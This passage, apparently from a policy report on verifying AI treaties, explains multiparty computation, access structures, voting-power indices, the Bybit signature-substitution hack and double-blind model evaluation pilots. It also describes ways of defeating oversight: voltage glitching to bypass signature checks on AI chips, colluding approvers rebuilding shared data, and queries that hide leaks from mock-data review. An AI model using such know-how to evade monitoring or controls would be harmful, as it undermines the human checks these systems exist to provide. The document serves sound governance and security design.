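Phala deliberately lets nobody skip the delay, even to remove a program found to be leaking data, so that every change is visible in advance. A verification system might prefer to delay new queries but drop old ones immediately, because dropping a query reveals nothing. But approvers friendly to B could then drop the query about large training runs on the day B starts one.

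### Computing on shares

All these systems gather the data inside a protected machine. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting several hosts compute on shares of the data. Suppose B and C want to report how much computation they used in total, and A, D and E run the hosts. B's figure is 420 and C's is 310, in some large unit. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 1,000, and gives one to each host:

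| | A | D | E | Sum (modulo 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's figure | 137 | 655 | 628 | 420 |
| C's figure | 902 | 44 | 364 | 310 |
| Each host's total | 39 | 699 | 992 | 730 |

Each host adds its two numbers without talking to the others. When they publish their totals, everyone learns that the sum is 730, but no host learns either figure from its own shares. B can still find C's figure by subtracting its own figure, 420, from 730. Any method of computing the same answer would allow this, because the leak comes from the query itself.

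Multiplication is harder because the hosts have to exchange disguised messages each time. If two figures are each the sum of three shares, their product is the sum of nine smaller products, and six of these combine numbers held by different hosts. Even a simple question like "Is this figure above the limit?" requires many multiplications of single bits. Because the hosts must carry out these steps together, a host that has not approved the query can stop, and the others get no answer, without any device needing to check a signature.

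The approvers could also use Shamir's shares with a 3-of-5 rule, which hides each secret in a parabola. The simple way to multiply two secrets is for each approver to multiply its shares of them, which gives it a point on a new curve. That curve has degree four, so it takes five points to determine. All five approvers therefore have to take part in every multiplication, even though any three could pool their shares and steal all the data. If the approvers prepare some shared random numbers in advance, three of them can finish a computation, but the preparation is extra work.

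Threshold decryption of answers is a form of joint control that needs less computation. B's machine runs the query alone and encrypts the answer with the approvers' public key, so that three of them must cooperate to read it. The approvers cannot tell from the encrypted answer which query produced it, so each should ask for an attestation that links the answer to the hash of an approved query before helping to decrypt it. They should also use a separate key for answers, because if B encrypted its full log under the same key, approvers who could decrypt the answers could also decrypt the log.

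### Estonia's tax and education records

The Estonian government has used multiparty computation on real records. About 43% of the students who enrolled in information technology courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of that period, and universities suspected that employers were luring them away. To check this, researchers needed to link tax records with education records, but privacy and tax-secrecy laws were an obstacle. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians linked the records in 2015 with Sharemind, a multiparty computation system from the Estonian company Cybernetica.

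The Ministry of Education and Research uploaded over 600,000 records of events such as enrolments and graduations, and the Tax and Customs Board uploaded over ten million records of tax payments. Their software split the data into three shares, much like B's and C's figures above. Cybernetica, the state's Information System Authority and the Ministry of Finance's computing centre each hosted one share in its own data centre. Statisticians at the Estonian Center for Applied Research sent queries and received only aggregated results. The one exception to this privacy was a list of the students' ID numbers, which the education ministry sent directly to the tax board so that the board would not have to upload everybody's taxes.

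Several bodies had to agree before the study could start. An association of technology companies and universities asked the questions, and the statisticians designed a study to answer them. The Data Protection Inspectorate accepted the privacy guarantees after a lengthy review. The tax board helped audit the code and test the system. Contracts then bound the data owners, the hosts and the statisticians. During the study, the analysis software restricted the statisticians to the study plan. This arrangement is closer to a disclosure rule than to a vote on every query, because the parties approved the permitted questions in advance.

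The education ministry did not run any of the hosts, so once it had uploaded its records, it depended on its contracts and the hosts' good behaviour to prevent other uses. State B would surely insist on hosting a share of its own data. It would also want to upload as little as possible. Bogdanov and colleagues instead chose to import detailed records and combine them afterwards, partly so that statisticians could ask for more detail without a new upload if the plan changed. That is convenient for research, but under a treaty only the hosts' refusal would prevent A from running a much more intrusive query.

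The joint computation also gave better data than the tax board's usual method, which releases incomes only for groups of at least three similar people. When the statisticians also ran the study with that method, they lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group. Bogdanov (2015) reported an earlier test in which the same rule excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students.

The Estonian hosts needed less protection from each other than rival states would. Their version of Sharemind is secure against passive adversaries, meaning hosts that follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. It is reasonable to expect two public bodies and a company under contract to follow the instructions, but not to expect the same of A and B. Methods that also protect against hosts that break the rules were less developed. Bogdanov and colleagues mention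 one prototype, for comparing firms' financial performance, which handled 2,500 records.

### Sealed warrants

Joint control can also leave a record of who authorized what. In 2014, Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed a protocol for surveillance warrants. The White House was then planning to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require the National Security Agency to get a court order before seeing them. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* summarizes the protocol as having three main parties: a data source such as a phone company, an investigator, and a court.

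When the court issues an order, it also publishes a sealed version. A simple way to make the seal is to hash the order together with a long random number and publish the result. Nobody can work out the order from the hash, and the court cannot swap in a different order later. The investigator can read a record only if the court has issued a valid order for it and published the seal. The phone company does not necessarily learn which record the investigator read. If someone later challenges the court, it can open the seal so that everyone can check what it authorized.

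The same protocol could work for AI verification, with the approvers as the court. They could authorize A to look at a particular training run in B's data centre without warning B. This might catch a cheat before it could hide the evidence, but B would no longer know what it was verifying or be able to refuse. It could only count the published seals and demand to see the orders later. The court could still issue an unjustified order, and the protocol would expose this only if someone made the court open the seal. A treaty could solve that problem by requiring every seal to be opened automatically after, say, two years.

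Felten's group found its method reasonably fast even for data on a national scale. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) later described practical protocols for two other tasks, finding people who appear on several lists and following chains of contacts from a suspect. Protocols designed for one kind of search can be fast, but each new kind of query may need a new protocol, which the approvers would also have to understand.

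### Ways around the approvers

A device that checks signatures protects the data only as long as the device itself works. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a signature, so that it accepts unsigned firmware. The attacker then doesn't need any of the approvers, so raising the threshold from three to five would make no difference. A flaw in the firmware could compromise every machine at once, whereas a physical attack like this might work on only one at a time. *International Security Applications* adds that if the devices also enforce limits, a state that learned to bypass the limits on its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

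Multiparty computation has no single device for an attacker to defeat. Someone who breaks into two of five hosts under a 3-of-5 rule learns nothing, provided the protocol can withstand hosts that misbehave. But three approvers who collude can combine their shares outside the protocol, rebuild the data, and run any query they like on an ordinary computer. Neither the other two approvers nor B would notice. The three would also get all the data ever uploaded under those shares, perhaps from dozens of data centres. Sealed warrants would not help, because the three would have no reason to publish a seal.

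Three colluding approvers can also authorize any query on a device, but they are more likely to leave evidence. They have to sign an update and get it onto B's machine, where B could notice the installation and the new hash in the attestation. The signed file would prove who had approved it. But they might keep the file secret until they used it, and as Petrie and Aarne point out, it is hard to prove that a party has never signed something. To prevent secret approvals, the device could accept an update only with proof that it had already appeared in a public ledger.

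A system can use both methods. B could encrypt its log with a key that exists only inside the enclave, then encrypt it again with the approvers' public key. To read the log without permission, someone would have to break into the enclave and recruit three approvers. The log would also become unreadable if the enclave failed or three approvers lost their keys, but B could keep its own copy, and a hash recorded at the start would show whether it was genuine. For a small number of very sensitive records, the inconvenience seems worthwhile.

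### Cost and scale

Checking five signatures takes a tiny fraction of a second, so almost all of a device's overhead comes from monitoring and protecting the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 3% of the chips' computing power. They guess that developers might tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in costs ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong support from top leaders. Enclaves on ordinary processors also add little overhead. In Intel's measurements from August 2026, reported by Microsoft, protected virtual machines kept 97% to 99% of their normal speed on standard processor tests and 86% on a database. Howard and colleagues' framework handled about 65,000 writes per second on five machines.

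Multiparty computation takes far more computing and time for large models. Each host works on its own share of every number, so it does at least about as much arithmetic as the original computation. To repeat a training run of 10^26 operations this way, each of the five approvers would need a data centre large enough for the whole run. Most of the running time would also be spent waiting for messages. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel from Washington to Beijing through optical fibre, so a language model with 100 layers, each requiring ten rounds of messages, would take nearly a minute to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). The hosts could put their servers in the same building, but then each state's share would be within reach of its rival.

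Many useful queries don't involve the model itself, however. A report on the sizes and dates of forty training runs involves only eighty numbers, and the Estonian hosts processed over ten million records by multiparty computation. The method could already answer questions about the logs of the largest data centres, but it could not show whether B had uploaded true logs. For that, the approvers would still need a trustworthy device, or some other evidence, in B's data centre.

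Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it, and of the two methods, only enclaves are practical for that. Some groups have already piloted tests inside enclaves, and Microsoft offers one that covers a processor and an attached H100 chip. An H100 has less than 100 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. A frontier model therefore has to run on many chips, and all of them need protection, as do the links between them. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version could protect work on a single server but not yet across several, and that Nvidia did not claim it would resist sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the security features in AI chips and separate monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress,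 so for now A has to assume that B could defeat a device in B's own building.

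## Access structure: which combinations of parties can approve

A 3-of-5 rule treats the approvers as interchangeable. A, C and D could therefore approve the list of B's training runs over B's objection, and C, D and E could rewrite the ruleset against the wishes of both rival states. Neither A nor B is likely to sign a treaty on those terms. They could insist instead on a rule that lists every sufficient combination of approvers. Cryptographers call this list the access structure.

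### Listing the combinations

Suppose the parties agree that a change needs A, B and at least one of C, D and E. Under this both-rivals rule, the smallest sufficient combinations are ABC, ABD and ABE. Extra signatures don't invalidate an approval, so ABCD, ABCE, ABDE and ABCDE are sufficient too. Of the 32 coalitions five parties can form, counting single parties and the empty coalition, seven can approve a change.

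Cryptographers call an access structure monotone if adding an approver never undoes an approval. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, gave an example of a non-monotone rule: A and B can act together, but A, B and C cannot. He doubted that such a rule would have practical interest. It would also be hard to enforce on a device that counts signatures, because A and B could leave out C's signature.

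The k-of-n rules are only the simplest kind of monotone rule. Simmons (1991), in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, listed every structure in which each party has some role, treating structures that differ only in who plays which role as the same. There are two structures for two parties, five for three, twenty for four, and 180 for five. Only four of the twenty and five of the 180 are k-of-n rules. One of the four-party structures would suit a treaty between the United States and three allies in which any action needs approval from the United States, which therefore has a veto, and from at least two of the allies.

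The access structure also determines who can block a change. Under the both-rivals rule, either A or B can block alone, and C, D and E can block if all three refuse. In total, 25 coalitions can block and seven can approve. Under 3 of 5, there are 16 of each.

### Weighted votes

The easiest way to favour some parties is to give them more votes. Suppose A and B have three votes each, C, D and E have one each, and a change needs seven of the nine votes. This is the both-rivals rule again, because if either A or B refuses, the other four parties have only six votes. If a change needed only six, A and B could approve it without anyone else, and either could overrule the other with the help of C, D and E.

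Shamir had already suggested giving more shares of the secret to more senior people. For the seven-vote rule, the approvers would use a curve that takes seven points to determine, and A and B would hold three points each. Simmons disliked this method because the most privileged members have to protect the most secret information, which could become unmanageable in an organization with many ranks. But a state could protect three numbers without much difficulty. A device that counts signatures doesn't need extra shares, since it can store a weight next to each public key.

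Voting weights can misrepresent how much influence each party has. If A and B have four votes each, C has three, D and E have one each, and a change needs seven of the thirteen, any two of A, B and C can approve it. D and E never affect the result, because even A or B has only six votes with both of them. The firms and civil-society groups that D and E represent might not notice this until the first close vote.

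### Compartments for rival states

Some approval rules cannot be expressed by giving each party a weighted vote and setting a threshold for the total. Simmons imagined a treaty under which an action requires the agreement of at least two members of an American control team and two members of a Soviet one. Every American and one Soviet together could not approve it. Suppose two groups each contain two Americans and two Soviets, so both can approve the action. If one group trades a Soviet for an American from the other, the new groups have three Americans and one Soviet, and one American and three Soviets. The two groups' combined votes are unchanged, so at least one new group must still meet the threshold, even though the treaty allows neither to approve.

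Simmons called this a compartmented scheme. Each nation's team is a compartment with its own threshold, and a surplus in one compartment cannot make up for a shortage in another. The American and Soviet thresholds guard against a dishonest controller, since neither nation fully trusts its own people. Requiring both nations to agree protects each from the other.

The cryptography can be simple. Suppose the approvers' secret key is 7, modulo 17 as before, and is split into 3, 10 and 11, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. A holds 3, B holds 10, and C, D and E each hold 11. A, B and any one of the others can add their numbers to get the key. A and B alone know only that the key is 13 plus some unknown number, so every key is still possible. A, C, D and E together can't narrow down the key either without B's number. The same pieces also work for threshold decryption.

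A could split its piece, the 3, among three officials by giving each one a height on the line 3 + 5x. The heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 13 and 1 (modulo 17), and any two of them determine the line and so recover the 3. One bribed official could then neither approve a query for A nor reveal A's piece. Each state can choose its own internal rule. In another of Simmons's examples, the American side needs two generals, three colonels or five lieutenant colonels, and higher ranks can stand in for lower ones, while the Soviet side needs all three of its general-staff members.

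Simmons built his schemes from lines and planes. *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups* (Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini, 1998) later used ordinary Shamir schemes, first to recover a partial secret from each compartment and then to combine the partial secrets.

If C, D and E all hold the same number, a thief who steals it from E also has C's and D's pieces, and nobody can tell from the result which of the three took part. Separate signatures avoid both problems.

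In principle, cryptography can enforce any monotone access structure. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proved this in the 1980s by splitting the secret separately for every sufficient combination of parties. Their method soon becomes unwieldy. When any three of five approvers suffice, it splits the secret ten times and gives each approver six numbers to protect, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each approver one.

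### Levels of authority

Banks often want a senior person's approval to count for more without being required. Simmons considered a vault that either two vice presidents or three senior tellers can open. Two separate secret-sharing schemes would do this, but one vice president and two tellers could not open the vault together. A bank would probably find that unacceptable, because a vice president should at least be able to stand in for a teller.

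His solution, a multilevel scheme, places a secret line inside a secret plane. Both cross a public line at the same point, which is the secret. Vice presidents receive points on the secret line, and tellers receive points elsewhere on the plane. Any two vice presidents can reconstruct the line, and any three people can reconstruct the plane, so either group can find the secret.

In a simple scheme, people can safely publish some of the coordinates of their points and keep the rest secret, but doing so in this design can reveal the secret. If everyone in the bank published two of their three coordinates, the vice presidents' points would line up and reveal the upright plane that contains their secret line. Outsiders could then find the secret where the public line crosses that plane. Simmons avoided this by making the public line upright as well. States that adopt a complex access structure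 would need experts to check for mistakes like this.

A sufficiently large group of tellers can always open Simmons's vault without a vice president. *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* (Tassa, 2007) addresses this with rules that require, for example, three employees, including at least one department manager. An equivalent rule for AI verification might require three of the five approvers, including at least one of the rivals A and B. The only difference from a 3-of-5 rule is that C, D and E could not approve a change on their own.

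Tassa's method gives junior members the slope of Shamir's curve instead of its height. On the earlier curve, 7 + 3x + 2x², A and B keep their heights, 12 and 4. The slope at position x is 3 + 4x, so C, D and E receive 15, 2 and 6 (modulo 17). Together, those three can work out the terms 3x + 2x², but the secret, which is the curve's height at zero, could still be any value. If A joins D and E, they can subtract those terms from A's height at position 1 to get the secret, 12 − 3 − 2 = 7.

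Some choices of positions don't work. If A and B were at 1 and 3 and C at 2, A and B could already calculate C's slope, because a parabola's slope at the midpoint equals its average slope between the two ends. Tassa showed that random positions almost always avoid this problem, and that numbering the participants in order of rank works if the prime is large enough. Ernest Brickell had earlier found schemes for Simmons's version of the problem in which each share is no larger than the secret, but according to Tassa, setting up one of them could require an exponential number of checks.

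### Measuring voting power

A party's influence can differ greatly from its number of votes, so political scientists use indices of voting power. The Banzhaf index counts, for each party, the approving coalitions that would fail if that party left. Under the both-rivals rule, all seven approving coalitions need both A and B. C is essential only to ABC, D only to ABD, and E only to ABE. The counts add up to 17, so A and B each have 7/17 of the voting power, or 41.2%, and C, D and E each have 1/17, or 5.9%.

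The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, is the share of possible signing orders in which an approver's signature completes the approval. Five approvers signing one at a time can do so in 120 orders. C completes the approval only by signing third, after A and B. A and B can sign in either order, as can D and E afterwards, so this happens in four orders, or 3.3%. D and E each have the same share. A and B divide the remaining 108 orders equally, for 45% each.

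| Rule | Coalitions that can approve | Coalitions that can block | Banzhaf: A or B | Banzhaf: C, D or E | Shapley–Shubik: A or B | Shapley–Shubik: C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16 | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any three, including A or B | 15 | 17 | 24.1% | 17.2% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Weighted, six of nine votes | 10 | 22 | 36.4% | 9.1% | 35% | 10% |
| Both rivals plus one (seven of nine votes) | 7 | 25 | 41.2% | 5.9% | 45% | 3.3% |
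| 5 of 5 | 1 | 31 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The shares always add up to 100%, so they don't show how easily the group can act. Each approver has 20% under both 3 of 5 and 5 of 5. But the other four approvers can vote in 16 ways, and E's vote decides the outcome in six of these under 3 of 5 and only one under 5 of 5.

They also combine the power to pass a change with the power to stop one. If the other four approvers vote by coin toss, then under 3 of 5, a proposal that A supports passes in 11 of the 16 cases, and one that A opposes passes in five. Under the both-rivals rule, the numbers are seven and zero. A's share of the voting power has doubled and it can now block any proposal alone, but its chance of getting a query approved has fallen from 69% to 44%.

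Real approvers don't vote at random. If A and B always disagree, the both-rivals rule never approves anything, while 3 of 5 leaves the decision to C, D and E, because whichever rival wins over two of them gets its way. The indices still give A and B 20% each under 3 of 5. They can't predict either outcome because they don't account for what the parties want.

Both indices also leave out bargaining and pressure. A and B need only one more signature, so they can ask C, D and E in turn and accept whichever offer demands the least. C might sign in return for a trade deal unrelated to AI. If the firms behind D depend on export licences from A, A may in practice control two votes, although both indices still treat D as independent. The indices also ignore the power to decide which proposals come to a vote. They are still useful for checking a rule before anyone signs it, and in the thirteen-vote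 example they would immediately show that D and E had no power.

### Unanimity or a supermajority

The strongest disagreement about access structures is over whether each major state should have a veto. The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires every member of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each change. This makes it hard for any group to use the rules for its own political ends. But the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers slows agreement and probably loosens the rules. For verification, the most secretive approver could block any proposal to disclose more than it would accept.

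Small states would have little reason to join such an arrangement. They could act together as one approver, which is one way to understand bloc C. The bloc would then need an internal rule for when C signs, much as each compartment does in Simmons's treaty.

The alternative is to require a majority or supermajority of votes, with more votes for some states than others. Even large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Any major state without enough votes to block a change would have to worry about collusion. The others could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in that state, or pressure a leading developer state into sharing its technology. *International Security Applications* therefore predicts that major states will bargain for enough votes for a veto. It gives this number as n − k, but blocking a change takes n − k + 1 votes, or three of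 the nine under the seven-vote rule.

Of the two weighted rules in the table, the seven-vote rule in effect gives A and B a veto each, while the six-vote rule lets the other parties together outvote either of them. If B were using its veto to hide a dangerous training programme, the six-vote rule would let A, C, D and E approve the query that exposes it. *International Security Applications* accepts that a supermajority could usefully restrain a state that was gaining too much power, and suggests that states might agree to this if none of them knew which one would eventually need restraining. But A and B are already the two leading developers, so they would probably expect it to be one of them.

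B also has more reason to fear collusion over queries than over limits on chips. The approvers can lift an unfair limit at the next vote, but once A learns the sizes and dates of B's training runs, they cannot undo the disclosure. Strict approval therefore suits queries that reveal new details, while a supermajority may be enough for narrow questions whose answers would be of little use to a spy.

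A state's votes could be divided among several representatives as a compromise, but its government would have a strong incentive to make them all vote the same way, as *International Security Applications* predicts, and they would become one large vote again. For example, A might give one of its three votes to its government, one to its parliament and one to its academy of sciences. Under the seven-vote rule, either the parliament or the academy could then join B, C, D and E to pass a change that A's government opposed.

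### What a seat for civil society adds

Under the both-rivals rule, E's signature matters only when A and B agree and both C and D refuse. E can then block an arrangement that suits only the two rivals. That could be valuable, but only if E is willing to refuse. A rule requiring A, B and E would give E a full veto, which the two states would probably resist. They might more readily let E certify something specific that they cannot easily check themselves.

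Suppose the approvers want to ask, "Did any training run use a file on this list?" The list might contain hashes of datasets that teach a model how to make biological weapons, and the parties would keep it secret to avoid drawing attention to the data. B couldn't then tell whether A had added the hash of one of B's confidential files. If A had, A would learn from a "yes" that B had trained on that file.

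Online services face a similar problem when they search for images of child sexual abuse. Private hash matching lets a service compare users' images with a list of known illegal ones, without showing users the list or showing the service any images that don't match. Users have to trust that the list contains nothing else, such as political material that a government wants to track. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes protocols that let outside groups certify that they approve the list. Another protocol proves that a particular lawful image is not on it, and a third eventually notifies users whose images the system wrongly matched.

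B could use equivalents of all three. E could examine the list in confidence and certify it. B could demand proof that certain files were not on the list, preferably without revealing to A which files concerned it. Delayed notice of false matches would let B challenge a mistaken "yes". Scheffler and colleagues caution that technology alone cannot fully settle whether a list or the software that uses it deserves trust.

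The organizations that supply a list can have an access structure of their own. Under its plan for scanning photos uploaded to its cloud service, Apple (2021) would have included an image's hash only if at least two child-safety organizations, in countries under different governments, had submitted it independently. This was a compartmented rule with countries as the compartments, so even ten organizations in one country would not have been enough. Apple could not legally hold the images to check them, and it assumed that an organization might submit the wrong ones by mistake or under coercion. Auditors would have been able to confirm that the final list contained only the overlap between the submissions. Apple dropped the plan after widespread criticism, but the rule would suit a treaty, where an entry could count only if organizations in both A's and B's territory had submitted it.

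Another design puts the certificates on the device. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), several curators sign each entry, and the device treats the content as harmless if any of the required signatures fails. Storage grows in proportion to the number of signatures, which would hardly matter for a list of a few thousand datasets. The signatures also prove which curators chose to list an item, so if B later found its own file on the list, it could show everyone that E had approved it. E's approval would mean little unless its staff could recognize a file that didn't belong there and A let them see the data behind the hashes.

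## Informed approval: what an approver agrees to

Whole programs are even harder to judge than entries on a list. When E approves a query, its signature covers only a hash of the query's file. The signature proves that E's key approved the file with that hash, but not that anyone at E read the file, let alone worked out what the answers would tell state A.

Suppose A proposes a query that adds up the computation used in each of B's provinces. E might trust A's description and sign the hash that A sends. A more careful E would read the program, confirm that it matches the hash, and check that it does only what A described. But if a province has only one data centre, the province's total is that data centre's exact figure. The code would contain no mistake, and E would see the problem only by considering what A already knows about where B's data centres are. E's signature therefore doesn't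 show whether E approved only a hash, the program itself, or what the program's output would reveal to A.

### Valid signatures at Bybit

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The money was in a wallet that required at least three signatures for each transaction. The hackers got three valid signatures from Bybit's own signers without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

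Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed how this happened. Bybit's signers used a website run by Safe, the wallet's maker. The hackers got into the computer of a Safe developer and added a few lines to the site's code. The site worked normally for everyone else, but when one of Bybit's signers opened a transfer from this wallet, the new code did the following:

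1. It saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different instruction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signing.
3. It put the real transfer back next to the new signature, so the next signer would again see a routine transfer.

The substituted instruction made the wallet run the hackers' code as if it were the wallet's own. That code had a function named "transfer", which moved no money but overwrote the stored location of the wallet's program. From then on, the wallet ran a program that let the hackers empty it. The equivalent for the five approvers would be signing what looks like a small change to the reporting limit and thereby handing the whole verification system to someone else.

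The signers' own devices may have displayed the real instruction, but it would have been hard to read. The most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in the operation-type field, and most of the rest was a long string of digits. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction that looked similar that January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and approved without checking carefully. Bybit also had an AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests that it probably did not cover the developer's machine or the website's code. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because a fourth signer would have seen the same false screen.

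Ordinary users make similar mistakes. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced with cryptocurrency wallets. When deciding whether to sign, 64% mainly trusted a familiar interface or brand, and only 32% relied on data they could verify. In a second study, 30 people looked at simulated requests, and 43% were willing to sign one from a suspicious contract, the same share as for an ordinary spending request. Participants rated the two as about equally risky. The samples were small, and a state would presumably employ more careful people, but Bybit's signers made this kind of mistake while handling an enormous sum.

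Qin and Duan then built a tool that translates signing requests into plain language. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used it were better at spotting risky requests. Such a tool would help approvers who can't read code, but it also puts more software between the approver and the file, and the Bybit hackers took control of that kind of software. Each approver should therefore run its own translator. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends recomputing the hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the signing device.

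Another remedy is to limit what a routine approval can do. Rivas and colleagues point out that a wallet that could only transfer money would have given the hackers no such instruction to exploit. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers each work out the effects of the exact bytes they are about to sign. Their approval then covers only those effects, works only once and counts against a budget, while changes to the wallet's own program require a separate procedure. A verification system could similarly have a form for routine changes with room for only a number and a date, so that nobody could disguise new firmware as a routine change.

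### From readable source to a measured program

An approver that has read a query still needs to confirm that the hash matches it. People read source code, but a machine usually runs a compiled version, and the device hashes that version. The approver can compile the source and compare hashes, but with ordinary software the hashes often differ even when everyone is honest, because the compiler includes details such as the time or a folder name in the compiled file.

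A build is reproducible if the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Developers achieve this by removing details that vary between builds and specifying exactly which compiler and libraries to use. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that without reproducible builds, a user can see that an enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one. With reproducible builds, B can build the query in its own laboratory, and E can ask a university it trusts to do the same. Every honest builder gets the same hash, so even one mismatch signals a problem.

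Approvers have to check the device's firmware, its operating system, and the software that starts the query, as well as the query itself, because all of these could leak data. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, and the attestation includes every hash. Besides checking these hashes, an approver sends the device a fresh random number to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

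The lowest layers are the exception, because only the manufacturer can read and rebuild a processor's internal code and its security firmware. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same code, so the machine's operator can't use it to target one victim. B may find that less reassuring if the manufacturer is in A.

A reproducible build also reproduces any backdoor in the source. If all five approvers use the same compromised compiler, it could insert the same backdoor into all five copies, and their hashes would still match. Somebody has to examine the source and the compiler, and matching hashes only ensure that the results of that examination apply to the program on the machine.

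### Two organizations and five rows of data

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, open-source software that lets outsiders run approved programs on data they cannot see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe an early trial in 2023 with the video site Dailymotion. Researchers wanted to know whether the site's algorithm disproportionately favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their program using made-up data, Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real data, and the researchers learned that the algorithm did not. Only Dailymotion had to approve the program, because only its data was at risk.

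In 2024, OpenMined tested two-party approval with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. They wanted to show that an evaluator could test a company's model without seeing the model, and without the company seeing the test questions. Because real secrets would have been too risky for a first attempt, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure.

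Each side first put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. Using the mock versions, a researcher could write and try out the test without access to either secret. The researcher then submitted the program with policies on what data it could use, how it could run, and who would receive the results.

Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the program and these policies, and could check the enclave's attestation. They then signed all the code that would run, without seeing each other's data. A shared log let both sides review every action. After both had approved, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher, and shut down, erasing what was left.

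The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent almost all of the remaining time preparing, reviewing and approving the program. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues see this as the main result and want later research to avoid the half-hour of governance. Participants said they faced too much technical detail and would have liked something simple, like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website.

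For a treaty, a padlock would be useful for confirming that a machine is running a program the approvers have already studied, but it would be a bad substitute for review. It would encourage approvers to trust a familiar symbol on a screen, as Bybit's signers did, and it would not show whether a query reveals too much. The half-hour is better understood as a minimum, because both sides wanted the test to succeed, the assets were public, and nobody had to search the code for a trick by a hostile intelligence service.

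Mock data can speed up the review of an honest proposal. If A proposed the query that lists B's runs, E could run it on a few invented logs and see how much detail it released. E could also check how the answer changed when one run got larger. However, a malicious program could release little on the mock logs and release more only when it found something that appears in the real ones, such as the name of a particular laboratory. E would have to read the code to find that condition.

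### Gemini and the private prompts

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the main shortcoming of the 2024 pilot was that it protected no real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that did protect real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that a model that has seen the questions in advance can get a misleadingly good score. If the evaluator sends its questions to the company, they may end up in the training data, even by accident. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator its model, which companies rarely do.

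Two organizations tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking organization, had never shown to any model. The prompts were meant to elicit dangerous material on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI ran its test on one H100 chip, and its staff decrypted and judged the outputs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts.

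Code is harder to approve when parts of it are secret. In the earlier pilot, each side could read everything that would run, but the code that operates a commercial model can be secret, as can an evaluator's scoring method. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore propose letting each side black out parts of its program. Complicated programs are built from smaller functions, and the most basic of these, such as adding two lists of numbers, reveal nothing. The hidden parts may call only functions on an allow-list, which contains such basic operations and nothing that could send data out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden code against the list and attests to the result. Each side then reviews the visible code and this attestation, and the program runs only if both approve.

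The pilot did not fully achieve this. Trask, Messing and colleagues list three gaps:

- Some of Google's code used proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect everything, and the allow-list did not cover everything either. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.
- The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But each build includes a private signing key as an input, so nobody else can reproduce it.
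- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

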